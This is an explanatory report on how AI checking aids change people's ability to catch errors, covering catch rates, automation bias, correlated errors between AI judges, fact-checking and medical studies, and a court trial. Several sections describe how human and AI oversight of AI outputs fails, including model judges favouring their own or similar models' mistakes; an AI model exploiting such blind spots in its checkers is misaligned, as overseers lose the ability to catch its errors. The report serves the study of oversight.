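# Giving and Withdrawing AI Tools Where People Check AI Outputs

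## What an access change is and how error detection is measured

Many organisations now use AI systems to produce work that a person must approve before it takes effect. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes how clinicians who used to write messages or reach diagnoses themselves now often review a model's output and accept, reject or revise it. Courts, police forces, software companies and drug regulators have similar arrangements. The reviewer is the last check on the work, and increasingly uses AI tools too. Someone has to decide who gets those tools, for which tasks, and when to withdraw them.

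Suppose a language model at a clinic drafts replies to patients' questions, and a nurse approves each reply before it goes out. The clinic also gives the nurse a second tool, which compares the draft with the patient's record and highlights sentences that look wrong. Whether a wrong dose reaches the patient depends on whether the draft contains one, whether the second tool highlights it, and whether the nurse has the knowledge and attention to notice it unprompted. The clinic can change any one of these without changing the other two, although people tend to group all three under "human oversight". For example, a better drafting model makes fewer errors, but it doesn't make the nurse better at finding those that remain.

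The highlighting tool is a checking aid, an AI tool that helps a person find errors. In medical imaging there is no separate draft, so the person checks the aid's own output. Software marks a mammogram, and the radiologist judges whether each mark shows a cancer. Radiologists should catch tumours they might otherwise overlook and reject marks on healthy tissue, which are wrong outputs. The measures below work for both arrangements, with tumours taking the place of errors.

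An access change is a decision to grant, restrict, replace or withdraw an AI tool that people use in their work. The clinic grants access to the highlighting tool by first switching it on for the nurses, and restricts access by limiting the tool to certain tasks, such as routine prescription renewals. Moving to another product replaces the tool, as does a vendor's update to the underlying model, though less visibly. The clinic withdraws the tool by switching it off. A rollback is a return to the earlier way of working after any of these changes.

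To judge such a decision, the clinic needs to know how it affects the nurse's ability to catch errors. This section uses six main terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | The share of real errors that the checker finds | The drafts contain 20 wrong doses and the nurse finds 14: 70% |
| False alarm rate | The share of correct items that the checker wrongly flags | The nurse sends back 49 of 980 sound drafts: 5% |
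| Over-reliance | Doing worse than one would alone because one followed a wrong AI output | The nurse would have noticed a doubled dose, but the tool left it unmarked and she passes it |
| Under-reliance | Staying wrong although the AI output was right | The tool marks the doubled dose and the nurse dismisses the mark |
| Automation bias | The tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own search for evidence | The nurse stops opening the patient's record and reads only the highlighted sentences |
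| Deskilling | A fall in unaided performance after a period of working with an aid | After a year with the tool, the nurse finds fewer wrong doses on a day when it is down |

Automation bias is a habit, and over-reliance is the harm it causes on a particular item. Training does not reliably remove either. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which physicians with 20 hours of instruction in using AI were still 14 to 18 percentage points less accurate when a language model gave them wrong recommendations. Researchers have also measured automation bias in radiologists reading mammograms and deskilling in doctors who perform colonoscopies.

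*EduPanel* (2026) reports both rates for experts who reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. Some of the ratings contained planted errors, which researchers insert on purpose to test whether the checker finds them. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They also often recognised a bad output without acting on it. They revised their own ratings in 21% of the instances with a planted error and in 17% of those without one. A catch rate therefore depends on what counts as a catch, and a checker who notices an error but still approves the output has not caught it.

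### Why rare errors slip through

A good drafting model makes few mistakes, which makes the remaining ones harder to find. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) made it widely known in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. When they cut the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

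Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the effect in radiologists at work rather than ordinary people in a laboratory. Over nine months they added 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal screening workload of a hospital practice with fourteen radiologists. They added them slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of what the radiologists read. Nine months after the last insertion, six of the same radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one session of about three hours, where half the cases had cancer. The practice had missed 30% of these cancers in the clinic, while the six radiologists missed 12% of them in the session. The false positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, but that difference was not statistically significant.

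Seven of the 15 cancers that the practice missed in the clinic were plainly visible, since all six readers found them in the later session. The comparison isn't perfect, because the clinic was real work and the later session was an obvious experiment, so the settings differed in more than the number of cancers. But changing only the number of cancers is impossible, because radiologists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer. If anything, they would probably try harder when they thought the patients were real.

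*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate two possible reasons why people miss more targets when targets are rare. People may become less able to tell a target from everything else (lower sensitivity), or they may want more evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion). Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity (a standardised difference of 0.13) but made the criterion much stricter (1.80). Professionals showed no reliable difference from novices. Telling people after every item whether they had been right made the shift in criterion larger, presumably because the feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Smaller studies reported bigger shifts, a common sign of publication bias, so 1.80 is probably too high.

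The explanation isn't settled. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes the misses mainly to drifting attention, based on 60 people who searched for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence. Another possibility is that thorough checking may not be worth the time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives the example of a short financial brief with a 5% chance of an error, where the loss is 27 minutes with a full check and an expected 30 minutes with no check. If errors become much rarer than that, skipping the check saves time. The paper tested its predictions on an AI reviewer, so it isn't evidence of how people behave, but the same arithmetic would apply to a busy nurse.

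Nearly all of the experimental evidence here comes from pictures, and we can only infer that people who check text behave in the same way. If they do, tests with many planted errors overstate how well people catch errors in ordinary work. About a quarter of the ratings in *EduPanel* concerned planted errors, and the same experts might well catch fewer than 44% if only one output in a hundred were wrong. Evans and colleagues suggested that their method of slowly adding known cases could serve as a routine audit, which would avoid the problem but take months to produce a result.

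### When an aid helps and when it harms

An aid's effect on the catch rate depends on whether it is right about the particular error the checker faces. *The message matters* summarizes this pattern for computer-aided detection, the older generation of software that marks suspicious areas on scans. Compared with working without the software, readers miss fewer cancers when it marks them correctly and more when it fails to mark them. Wrong marks produce extra false alarms.

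A short formula captures the first two of these effects:

aided catch rate = c × (catch rate where the aid is right) + (1 − c) × (catch rate where the aid is wrong)

Here c is the share of errors on which the aid is right, that is, the share it actually flags.

The following numbers are invented, to show how the formula behaves. Suppose the nurse alone catches 70% of the errors in the drafts. When the tool highlights an error she catches 85%, because she sometimes dismisses a correct highlight. When the tool leaves an error unmarked she catches only 45%, because she takes the missing highlight as a sign that all is well. If the tool is right on 90% of errors, her catch rate is 0.90 × 85% + 0.10 × 45% = 81%, a clear gain. If it is right on half of them, the result is 65%, and the clinic would do better without the tool. The break-even point is where the aided rate equals the unaided one:

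break-even c = (unaided rate − rate where the aid is wrong) ÷ (rate where the aid is right − rate where the aid is wrong)

With these numbers, that is (70 − 45) ÷ (85 − 45), or 62.5%, so an aid that finds 60% of all errors would do slight harm in this clinic.

Vendors usually quote accuracy over all items, which is the wrong number for c because most items contain no error. If 2% of drafts are wrong, a tool that never highlights anything is right on 98% of drafts but has a c of zero. The 45% shows over-reliance only if the nurse would have caught more of those same errors alone, and the errors the tool missed may be harder to catch. Comparing checkers who have the aid with checkers who don't, on the same errors, would separate the two explanations.

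Deskilling can lower the unaided rate while a tool is in use. Say the clinic has used the poor tool (c of 50%, catch rate 65%) for a year, and the nurse's unaided rate has slipped from 70% to 60%. Granting the tool was a mistake, since it lowered the catch rate from 70% to 65%, but withdrawing it now would lower the rate further, to 60%, at least until her skill came back. A decision to withdraw a tool therefore needs a new measurement of what people can do alone.

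The formula also leaves out false alarms, which have to be weighed against the extra errors caught. If 20 of 1,000 drafts contain an error, the nurse catches about 16 of them at the good tool's 81%, up from 14 before. But if the tool's stray highlights raise her false alarm rate from 5% to 8%, she also sends back 78 sound drafts instead of 49. She catches two more errors and asks for 29 more needless corrections. That may be worthwhile for drug doses but not for typing mistakes, and deciding requires knowing both the errors caught and the false alarms.

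Published tests often report either the catch rate or the false-positive rate, but not both. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had a range of AI reviewers check them. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. These catch rates are useful, but Litvak did not measure false positives, so we don't know how many baseless complaints a human editor would have to read to find the 93 errors.

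### Correlated errors

Correlated errors are errors that two checkers, human or machine, tend to make on the same items. They matter greatly for c because c covers only the items that the drafting system got wrong. An aid that runs on the same model as the drafting system, or on a similar one, is most likely to go wrong on those same items.

In a direct test with questions about medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models accepted their own mistakes more readily than other models' mistakes, even after accounting for how lenient each model was as a judge and how plausible each mistake looked. The models judged wrong answers from six models across five datasets without knowing which model had written each one. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that, even when the solver and the checker were different models, the checker let through more wrong answers when the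 two produced more similar solutions.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of how alike different companies' models are. Simple agreement can overstate similarity, because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. The measure therefore takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and divides by the largest value that difference could take. Zero means no more overlap than chance, and one means complete overlap. The measure also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement, whereas error consistency, the older measure it extends, counts them as agreement.

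They then had nine models judge 39 others on 8,707 hard questions without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of that correlation is legitimate, since better models resemble good judges and also deserve better scores. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but stayed statistically significant for all nine. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, however, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

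Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models overlapped more, even between different developers. Their evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions put to models from around 2024. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), a follow-up with much newer models, also found overlapping errors across developers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from rival companies, each picked the better of two responses in 400 pairs, with accuracies of 91% to 93%. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the standard formula for correlated votes, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation), the three judges provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

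A rough calculation converts this into c. Suppose one such model does the work and another checks it, and each is wrong on 8% of items. If their errors were independent, the checker would be right on 92% of the first model's errors. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 4.8% of items (0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92), which is 60% of the items the first model gets wrong. So c is about 40%. At that value, the nurse in the invented clinic catches 61% of errors, well below the 70% she catches alone, even though the aid is right 92% of the time. Real aids may do better. Hossain and colleagues studied judges choosing between two responses, and a tool that can look things up in the patient's record may have information that the drafting model lacked.

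Using an aid as different as possible from the model it checks would reduce shared errors, but it can also produce many false objections. In the same experiments, errors of the leading models and of small open-weight models (ones whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to run) had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were right just 66% of the time. On the same rough calculation, a small model would reach a c of about 55% on the strong model's errors, compared with 40% for a strong checker. It would also wrongly object to about a third of the sound items, which is more than any nurse would tolerate for long.

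The overlap also varies with the kind of error. Seven errors escaped all of Litvak's AI reviewers, and all seven were omissions, where he had deleted information from a paper. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) finds the same weakness in models that check AI-written clinical notes, and none of the five types of remedy it tested restored usable detection. A study of a different task suggests that human reviewers miss omissions about as often as they miss other errors. An aid with a respectable overall c may therefore have a very low c for omissions, and so be of little help to a nurse whose draft leaves out a drug allergy.

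The gain is also limited because people's errors can overlap with the aid's. An aid that finds only what the nurse would have found anyway can have a good c and still add nothing. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure this overlap before they adopt a tool. Clinicians first record their own diagnosis without help, the model is run on the same cases, and reviewers sort the cases into four groups: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the model wrong, and both wrong. In their worked example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. The model is right on 92.5% of all cases, but on only 84% of those that the clinician gets wrong. Joint errors are 2.1 times as common as they would be if the clinician and the model erred independently. Amoei and colleagues suggest 1.2 times as a possible limit for adoption.

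The overlap can grow once the tool is in use. Amoei and colleagues cite a sample of 58 cases from a trial in which a model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, and in 3% when it answered first. They therefore advise clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the model's. They also advise hospitals to repeat the audit after every significant update, because a new version can be more accurate on average and still fail more often where the clinicians fail.

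The proposed test requires many cases. At the error rates in the worked example, a clinician and a model whose errors were truly independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, because the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a harmful overlap in their errors. They would pass 60% of audits with 20,000 cases, but few hospitals can establish the correct diagnosis in that many cases before switching on a tool. When an audit is too small to decide, Amoei and colleagues recommend that the hospital either review more cases or restrict where clinicians may use the tool.

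## Fact-checking AI text: which form of help improves human raters

The nurse's catch rates in the previous section were invented. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), who worked mainly at Google DeepMind, measured comparable rates in people fact-checking AI-written text. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters, who could search the web, judged whether each sentence was accurate. The team used the majority view of three trained fact-checkers as the correct answer for each sentence.

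The team recruited the ordinary raters through Prolific, a website that finds people for paid studies, and selected them for general competence rather than skill at fact-checking. Individual raters were right on 75.1% of the sentences. The team also built an AI rater by training Gemini 1.5 Pro on human demonstrations, and it was right on 87.7%. The AI rater breaks a sentence into factual claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, explains what they imply for each claim, and gives a verdict on the sentence.

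On average, the people did much worse than the AI that was meant to help them. They could still be useful if they did better than the AI on some group of sentences that the team could identify in advance.

### Sending the difficult sentences to people

The team ran the AI rater 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted answers and took the most common verdict. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict. If more than 62% agreed, the team accepted the verdict, and otherwise people decided.

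Under this rule, people checked 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. The AI was right on 60.5% of them, and a majority vote of the human raters was right on 71.3%. Combining the two brought accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. The gain over the AI alone is small because the 10.8-point difference on 280 sentences amounts to only about 30 more correct answers. The gain may also be slightly overstated, since the team chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences it tested on.

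The rule can't catch the AI's confident mistakes. At 87.7% accuracy, the AI was wrong on about 236 sentences. About 111 of those were among the 280, and no person saw the other 125 or so.

### Ten ways of showing the AI's work

The team then tested whether the AI's research could help people with the difficult sentences, even though its verdicts on them were often wrong. Ten separate groups of about 72 raters took part. One worked without help. Eight saw various combinations of the AI's search results, the quotations it had selected as evidence, its reasoning, its verdicts and its confidence. The last saw a "debate" made up of two AI outputs, one with arguments that the sentence was accurate and the other with arguments that it wasn't.

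The table gives results for five of the ten groups on the 280 sentences.

| What the raters saw | Accuracy | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% (calculated) |
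| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

Only search results with quoted evidence raised accuracy significantly. Reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but raters also followed them when it was wrong. The 45% is an unpublished figure calculated from the other two numbers in that row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy. It means that about one rating in six went from right to wrong on sentences where the AI was wrong. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, because the unaided group judged the same sentences and did better. A verdict with only a confidence score also caused over-reliance. A verdict alone seemed to do some harm, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

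Search results alone and the debate had little effect in either direction, perhaps because raters ignored them. The debate put about twice as much text on the screen as the next longest form of help, and the team hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides, so a better debate might have helped more.

A lack of warning or effort doesn't fully explain the over-reliance. Raters saw warnings in several places on the screen that the material could mislead them. A further experiment offered double hourly pay to anyone who reached 80% accuracy. With this bonus, unaided raters did better on the sentences that the AI got wrong (67.1%, against 61.4% without it), but raters who saw reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters offered the same bonus.

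The weighted average from the previous section shows where the gain from evidence came from. There, c covered only errors. Here the raters judged true and false sentences alike, so c is the share of all 280 sentences on which the AI was right:

with evidence: 0.605 × 79.3% + 0.395 × 64.0% = 73.3%

without help: 0.605 × 71.3% + 0.395 × 61.5% = 67.4%

(One caption in the paper gives the unaided rate as 69.3%, but this calculation supports the 67.3% in the text.) Nearly 5 points of the roughly 6-point gain came from sentences the AI got right. When raters saw reasoning and verdicts, they gained about 9 points from those sentences and lost about 6.5 on the others.

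The best display therefore depends on how often the AI is right about the items people see. If the measured rates stayed the same, showing evidence alone would be better when the AI was right on fewer than about 74% of items, and adding reasoning and verdicts would be better above that. A company that tested both displays on an ordinary mix of sentences could easily choose the one with verdicts and then use it on difficult sentences, where it does worse. Where the AI is right nearly 90% of the time, accepting its verdict works better than either display. When aided raters judged the whole set in a later wave of the study, they still did worse than the AI alone.

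The case for evidence is weaker than the case against verdicts. The improvement with evidence had a p-value of 0.023, but the team compared nine forms of help with the same baseline. Even if none of them had any effect, there could be up to a 19% chance that at least one comparison would produce a result this strong. Evidence was also not significantly better than most of the other forms of help. The over-reliance on full explanations with verdicts is much harder to explain by chance (p below 0.001).

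The finding that evidence did no harm where the AI was wrong also needs qualifying. Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right, and a wrong verdict can rest on good quotations. Raters who read the quotations without the verdict could then reach the right answer. If the quotations were misleading, evidence might do as much damage as a verdict. The published accuracy figures also combine true and false sentences, so they don't show whether evidence helped raters catch more false sentences or wrongly flag fewer true ones.

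### The raters improved and the help stopped working

The team later ran another wave with the same pool of raters, with an average of 471 people in each of four conditions. Without help, individual raters were right on 82.7% of the whole set, up from 75.1% in the first wave, and on 74.1% of the 280 difficult sentences, up from 67.3%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference. The fullest form of help, which showed evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy on the difficult sentences to 70.0%.

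In the previous wave, raters with the fullest help scored slightly above the 67.3% of unaided raters. Between the waves, accuracy rose by less than 3 points with the fullest help and by nearly 7 points without help. This makes sense if raters who see the full display often adopt the AI's verdict. That verdict is right on 60.5% of these sentences, so adopting it lowers a good rater's accuracy more than a poor one's.

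Accuracy for the whole system changed less, because people decided only a small share of the sentences. It was 90.3% with unaided raters, 90.5% with evidence and 88.9% with the fullest help, all above the AI's 87.7%. The unaided raters and those with evidence worked at the same time, and the 0.2-point gap between them casts doubt on an earlier result. Between the two waves, the team had reported 91.3% for routing with evidence and 89.3% for routing with unaided raters. But those unaided ratings came from the first wave, while the raters who saw evidence could include people from every earlier experiment. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the larger gap.

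The team attributes the raters' improvement to practice on this task and on other teams' fact-checking tasks, but the published results compare waves rather than following individuals. Weaker raters may have lost interest while stronger ones came back, which would raise the average even if nobody learned. Raters could also do their own research online, so better search engines or private use of a chatbot by some raters might have raised the "unaided" rate. Remembering particular sentences probably explains little, because each person saw only a few dozen at a time. Testing newcomers and returning raters side by side would help separate practice from the other explanations.

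What someone who manages access to such a tool should do next depends on the explanation. If practice is responsible, the tool may suit new staff for their first months, and the organisation should test it again as they gain experience. If a change of people is responsible, the organisation should test it again when many people join or leave. In either case, a company that had used the second wave as its trial could reasonably have given raters the evidence display, and by the third wave it would have been paying for a tool with no measurable benefit. If it had instead chosen the fullest display because that did no harm on average, it would now be losing about 4 points on the sentences where it needed people most. The company would need a new comparison with unaided raters to discover either problem, because the tool's logs wouldn't show it.

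The risk of deskilling is another reason to repeat that comparison. The raters in this study worked for one or a few hours at a time, often without the tool, so the study doesn't show how daily use would affect their skills.

### Newer models and other tasks

Two follow-ups, both led by Rishub Jain, tried similar ideas with newer models. For the first, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions on subjects from graduate-level science to detecting deception, and used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the AI. Routing by confidence raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. There was less to gain, since people were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

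On the questions where the AI was least confident, the team showed people its two most likely answers, each with an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the AI was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong, so people mostly improved by agreeing with correct answers. The team also tried splitting each question into parts and asking people about the parts on which the AI was unsure. This helped with factual questions and long documents but not with deception, apparently because the parts were about the conversation's topic rather than the speaker's honesty.

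Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used stronger models, 416 raters and 3,957 items, most of them related to the oversight of AI systems. They showed raters three possible answers in random order and hid the AI's confidence, to make it harder to defer to the AI's top answer. Raters still did worse with this help on the items that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong. A majority of three raters was right on 36.7% of these items without help, but on only 20.6% with the three answers. A version that split up the task, using Google's Gemini, had a similar drop, from 36.2% to 21.8%.

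Overall accuracy showed little of this. With the three answers, it fell only from 62.5% to 61.7%, because people did 7.3 points better where Sonnet was right. With the split-up task, it rose to 64.5%. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy would have approved a tool with which people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors.

One part of the study comes close to measuring a catch rate directly. Raters reviewed plans for AI agents, and without help they recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe ones. With help they recognised 81.2% or 84.9%, depending on the form of help. They also approved more of the safe plans, so the tools lowered both false alarms and the catch rate.

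These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study and can't show that they assigned raters to conditions at random, so differences between the raters may explain some of the results. They also report that, on one set of questions, their software initially discarded 25.8% of the unaided raters' answers because of how people had typed them, but almost none from one aided group, whose screen controlled the format. This mistake, which anyone testing a checking aid could make, accounted for most of the tool's apparent advantage on those questions.

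In the DeepMind study, the best form of help was search results and quotations without an answer. Neither follow-up tested this, so the only direct evidence for it comes from that study, though Shi's results offer some indirect support. On factual look-up questions, Shi showed people three suggested answers from a model without web access, and human accuracy fell by 26.3 points. People could check little in those answers, whereas quotations from a web page at least lead back to a source.

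People may still be worth having as checkers despite their lower accuracy. In Shi's data, the errors of unaided people correlated with a model's errors at 0.41, while Sonnet's and Gemini's errors correlated at 0.60. A person working alone therefore adds more independent information than a second model does, but loses some of that independence after seeing the AI's answer. The team chose tasks because AI models still often failed at them, so people probably have less to correct in routine work.

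### Lay people and clinicians

Prolific workers aren't doctors or lawyers, and professional training might protect people against wrong advice. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared people with and without such training. The study asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 images, and the researchers arranged for the AI to be right on exactly 10. Some people saw only the AI's prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation by a language model.

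AI help raised lay people's average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, but it again helped where the AI was right and hurt where it was wrong. With the written explanations, people gained 13.4 points where the AI was right and lost 21.1 where it was wrong. With only the prediction, they gained 8.6 and lost 14.6. Explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether or not it was right. Because the AI was right on 10 of 12 images, help with explanations still raised accuracy on average, but it wouldn't if the AI were right on fewer than about 61%. The improvement came mainly from fewer false alarms, as accuracy on harmless moles rose by 11.1 points. Since half the images showed melanoma, the share of cancers caught must have risen by only about 1 point.

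In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. Wrong AI predictions hardly affected them, and they gained most from a prediction without an explanation, although the differences between the displays weren't statistically significant. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes the lead author's view that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion.

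This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. The physicians had a much harder task than the lay people, and on their own they put the correct disease first only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could hardly lower their accuracy. For a fairer comparison, the team gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI more than the physicians did. But participants counted as deferential if they were right only on cases where the AI was also right, which would often be true of someone who doesn't know skin diseases. The randomised trial in the previous section, in which wrong advice did mislead trained physicians, is a better guide to how much harm it can do.

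How skilled people are relative to the AI seems to matter more than their job title. The physicians' AI was right about 79% of the time on a task where they were mostly wrong, so even uncritical agreement would have raised their accuracy. The practised fact-checkers were better than their AI on the difficult sentences, so agreeing with it lowered their accuracy. Among lay people, those who deferred most had also been less accurate on their own (65.8% against 72.5%), so the people an AI could help most are also the easiest to mislead.

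Asking people for their own answer first may help, but the evidence from this study is weak. The share of physicians who counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's prediction and written explanation before answering. But after both rounds of answers, overall accuracy was the same in either order, for both physicians and lay people.

### AI critics

An AI critic writes comments that point to particular errors, which a person can then verify, instead of giving an answer. The best-known early example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI built to check code written by ChatGPT (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). OpenAI trained it largely on planted errors. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, described each bug, and checked that an existing AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked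 several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used these rankings to train CriticGPT.

CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. But it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with CriticGPT found about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

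This is partly because each contractor started from a draft that already contained the critic's comments. Contractors often deleted comments but less often added their own. The critic raised the catch rate above what a person would achieve alone, and the person then lowered the false alarm rate. This division of labour is useful when the critic finds the important errors, but it provides little protection against the important ones it misses. The contractors' disadvantage may be smaller in normal work, because people find ChatGPT's own bugs easier to spot than the inserted ones.

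More recent AI critics produce better comments. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 comments by AI systems and human referees on 82 papers in Nature-family journals. They rated whether each comment was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. On these criteria combined, the AI reviewers produced a higher share of good comments than each paper's top-rated human referee, although they still had trouble with correctness. Their comments also overlapped far more with one another than the human referees' comments did, so adding a second AI critic would bring fewer new points than adding a second person. The scientists rated the comments but didn't use them to referee a paper, so we don't know whether an editor with such a critic would catch more errors.

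People don't necessarily act on better comments, as the experts in *EduPanel* showed. Those experts also caught only 40% of the planted errors in which the AI overlooked something, compared with 51% of those in which it reported something that wasn't there. Raters might find it equally hard to question a critic when it flags nothing.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a different aid, for people who check the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. The aid was a display that listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. It helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. An organisation that judged its pilot by speed and user satisfaction would have granted access to the tool without learning that it didn't make people better at checking.

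## Reviewing debt claims in court: testing an aid before granting it

When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a court can rule for the plaintiff without a trial. This is called a default judgment. In debt cases, according to the research group Debt Collection Lab, it may allow the creditor to take part of the debtor's wages, seize money from a bank account or register a claim on property. Most people sued over debts don't respond, and some may never have received proper notice. With no opponent to point out problems, the court's own reviewer is the main check on the claim.

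The cases in this section come from debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts. *More Paper in California*, a report by the same group, explains that they must provide sworn business records to obtain a default judgment in California. In a file of about 55 pages, the reviewer has to find proof that the defendant agreed to the debt and a declaration sworn by someone who knows the records. Sworn evidence must also support the charge-off balance (the balance when the original lender wrote the debt off), the date of the last payment, the debtor's last known address, and the chain of companies that have owned the debt. The buyer must have sued within four years of the last payment and can't request more than the original complaint did.

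Staff attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County review up to 30,000 requests for default judgment a year, spending about four minutes on each. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether, 10% had amounts the court should have reduced, and 32% had errors the debt buyer should have corrected before judgment.

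### The assistant and the trial

The team, mostly from Stanford, worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build a "Default Assistant". For each requirement, the software retrieves the pages most likely to matter, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 copies out the relevant quotations and tables. The software searches the file for each of these and discards any it can't find. The model then uses the rest to write a verdict ("Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied") and an explanation with links to the quoted passages. This search guards against invented quotations but not against retrieving the wrong pages, and a link can't prove that a document is missing.

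When the AI was wrong, the fact-checkers in the DeepMind study did worse with a similar mix of evidence, reasoning and verdicts. A quotation from a court file may be easier to check than one from the web, but only a test with people could show whether that helps.

Sixty-six law students took part in a four-hour trial. It began with 80 minutes of training designed with one of the court's attorneys. The team randomly assigned students to work with or without the assistant and put the two groups in separate rooms. Each student received 12 real cases and had at most 10 minutes for each. If a student ran out of time, the software recorded the unfinished requirements as satisfied.

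The team then compared 204 pairs of reviews, each pairing an aided and an unaided review of the same case, so neither group had easier files. It doesn't explain why it used only 408 reviews when 66 students with 12 cases each could have produced 792. Three research assistants independently checked each file, taking about 14 minutes per check, and the majority answer counted as correct. They agreed only moderately on some requirements, so a few of the students' apparent mistakes may be points on which careful readers differ.

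### What the average gain contains

Accuracy rose from about 88% to 94% when students had the assistant, a gain of 5.3 percentage points, or 6.0% in relative terms. They also took 25.9% less time per requirement. In an earlier version of the paper, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026), the relative gain was 5.6%, before the team revised its dataset.

In the table, arrows run from unaided to aided reviews, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

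| Requirement | Accuracy | Time saved | Real defects caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit | 78% → 88%* | 34%* | 29 → 31 of 32 | 42 → 23 |
| Charge-off balance | 86% → 95%* | 30%* | 11 → 12 of 14 | 26 → 9 |
| Debtor's address | 85% → 92%* | 31%* | 13 → 12 of 19 | 25 → 9 |
| Chain of ownership | 88% → 93% | 18% | 3 → 3 of 6 | 22 → 11 |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% → 98% | 7% | No defects | 10 → 4 |
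| Sworn declaration | 97% → 99% | 30%* | No defects | 7 → 3 |
| Request matches complaint | 90% → 91% | 24%* | 11 → 17 of 18 | 13 → 18 |
| All seven | 88% → 94%* | 26%* | 67 → 75 of 89 | 145 → 77 |

Accuracy improved significantly on three requirements, all of which involved searching many pages for a particular fact. But accuracy is a poor measure here, because only 89 of the 1,428 judgments in each group concerned a real defect. Someone who approved everything without opening a file would have made 89 mistakes, compared with 91 for the aided students and 167 for the unaided students.

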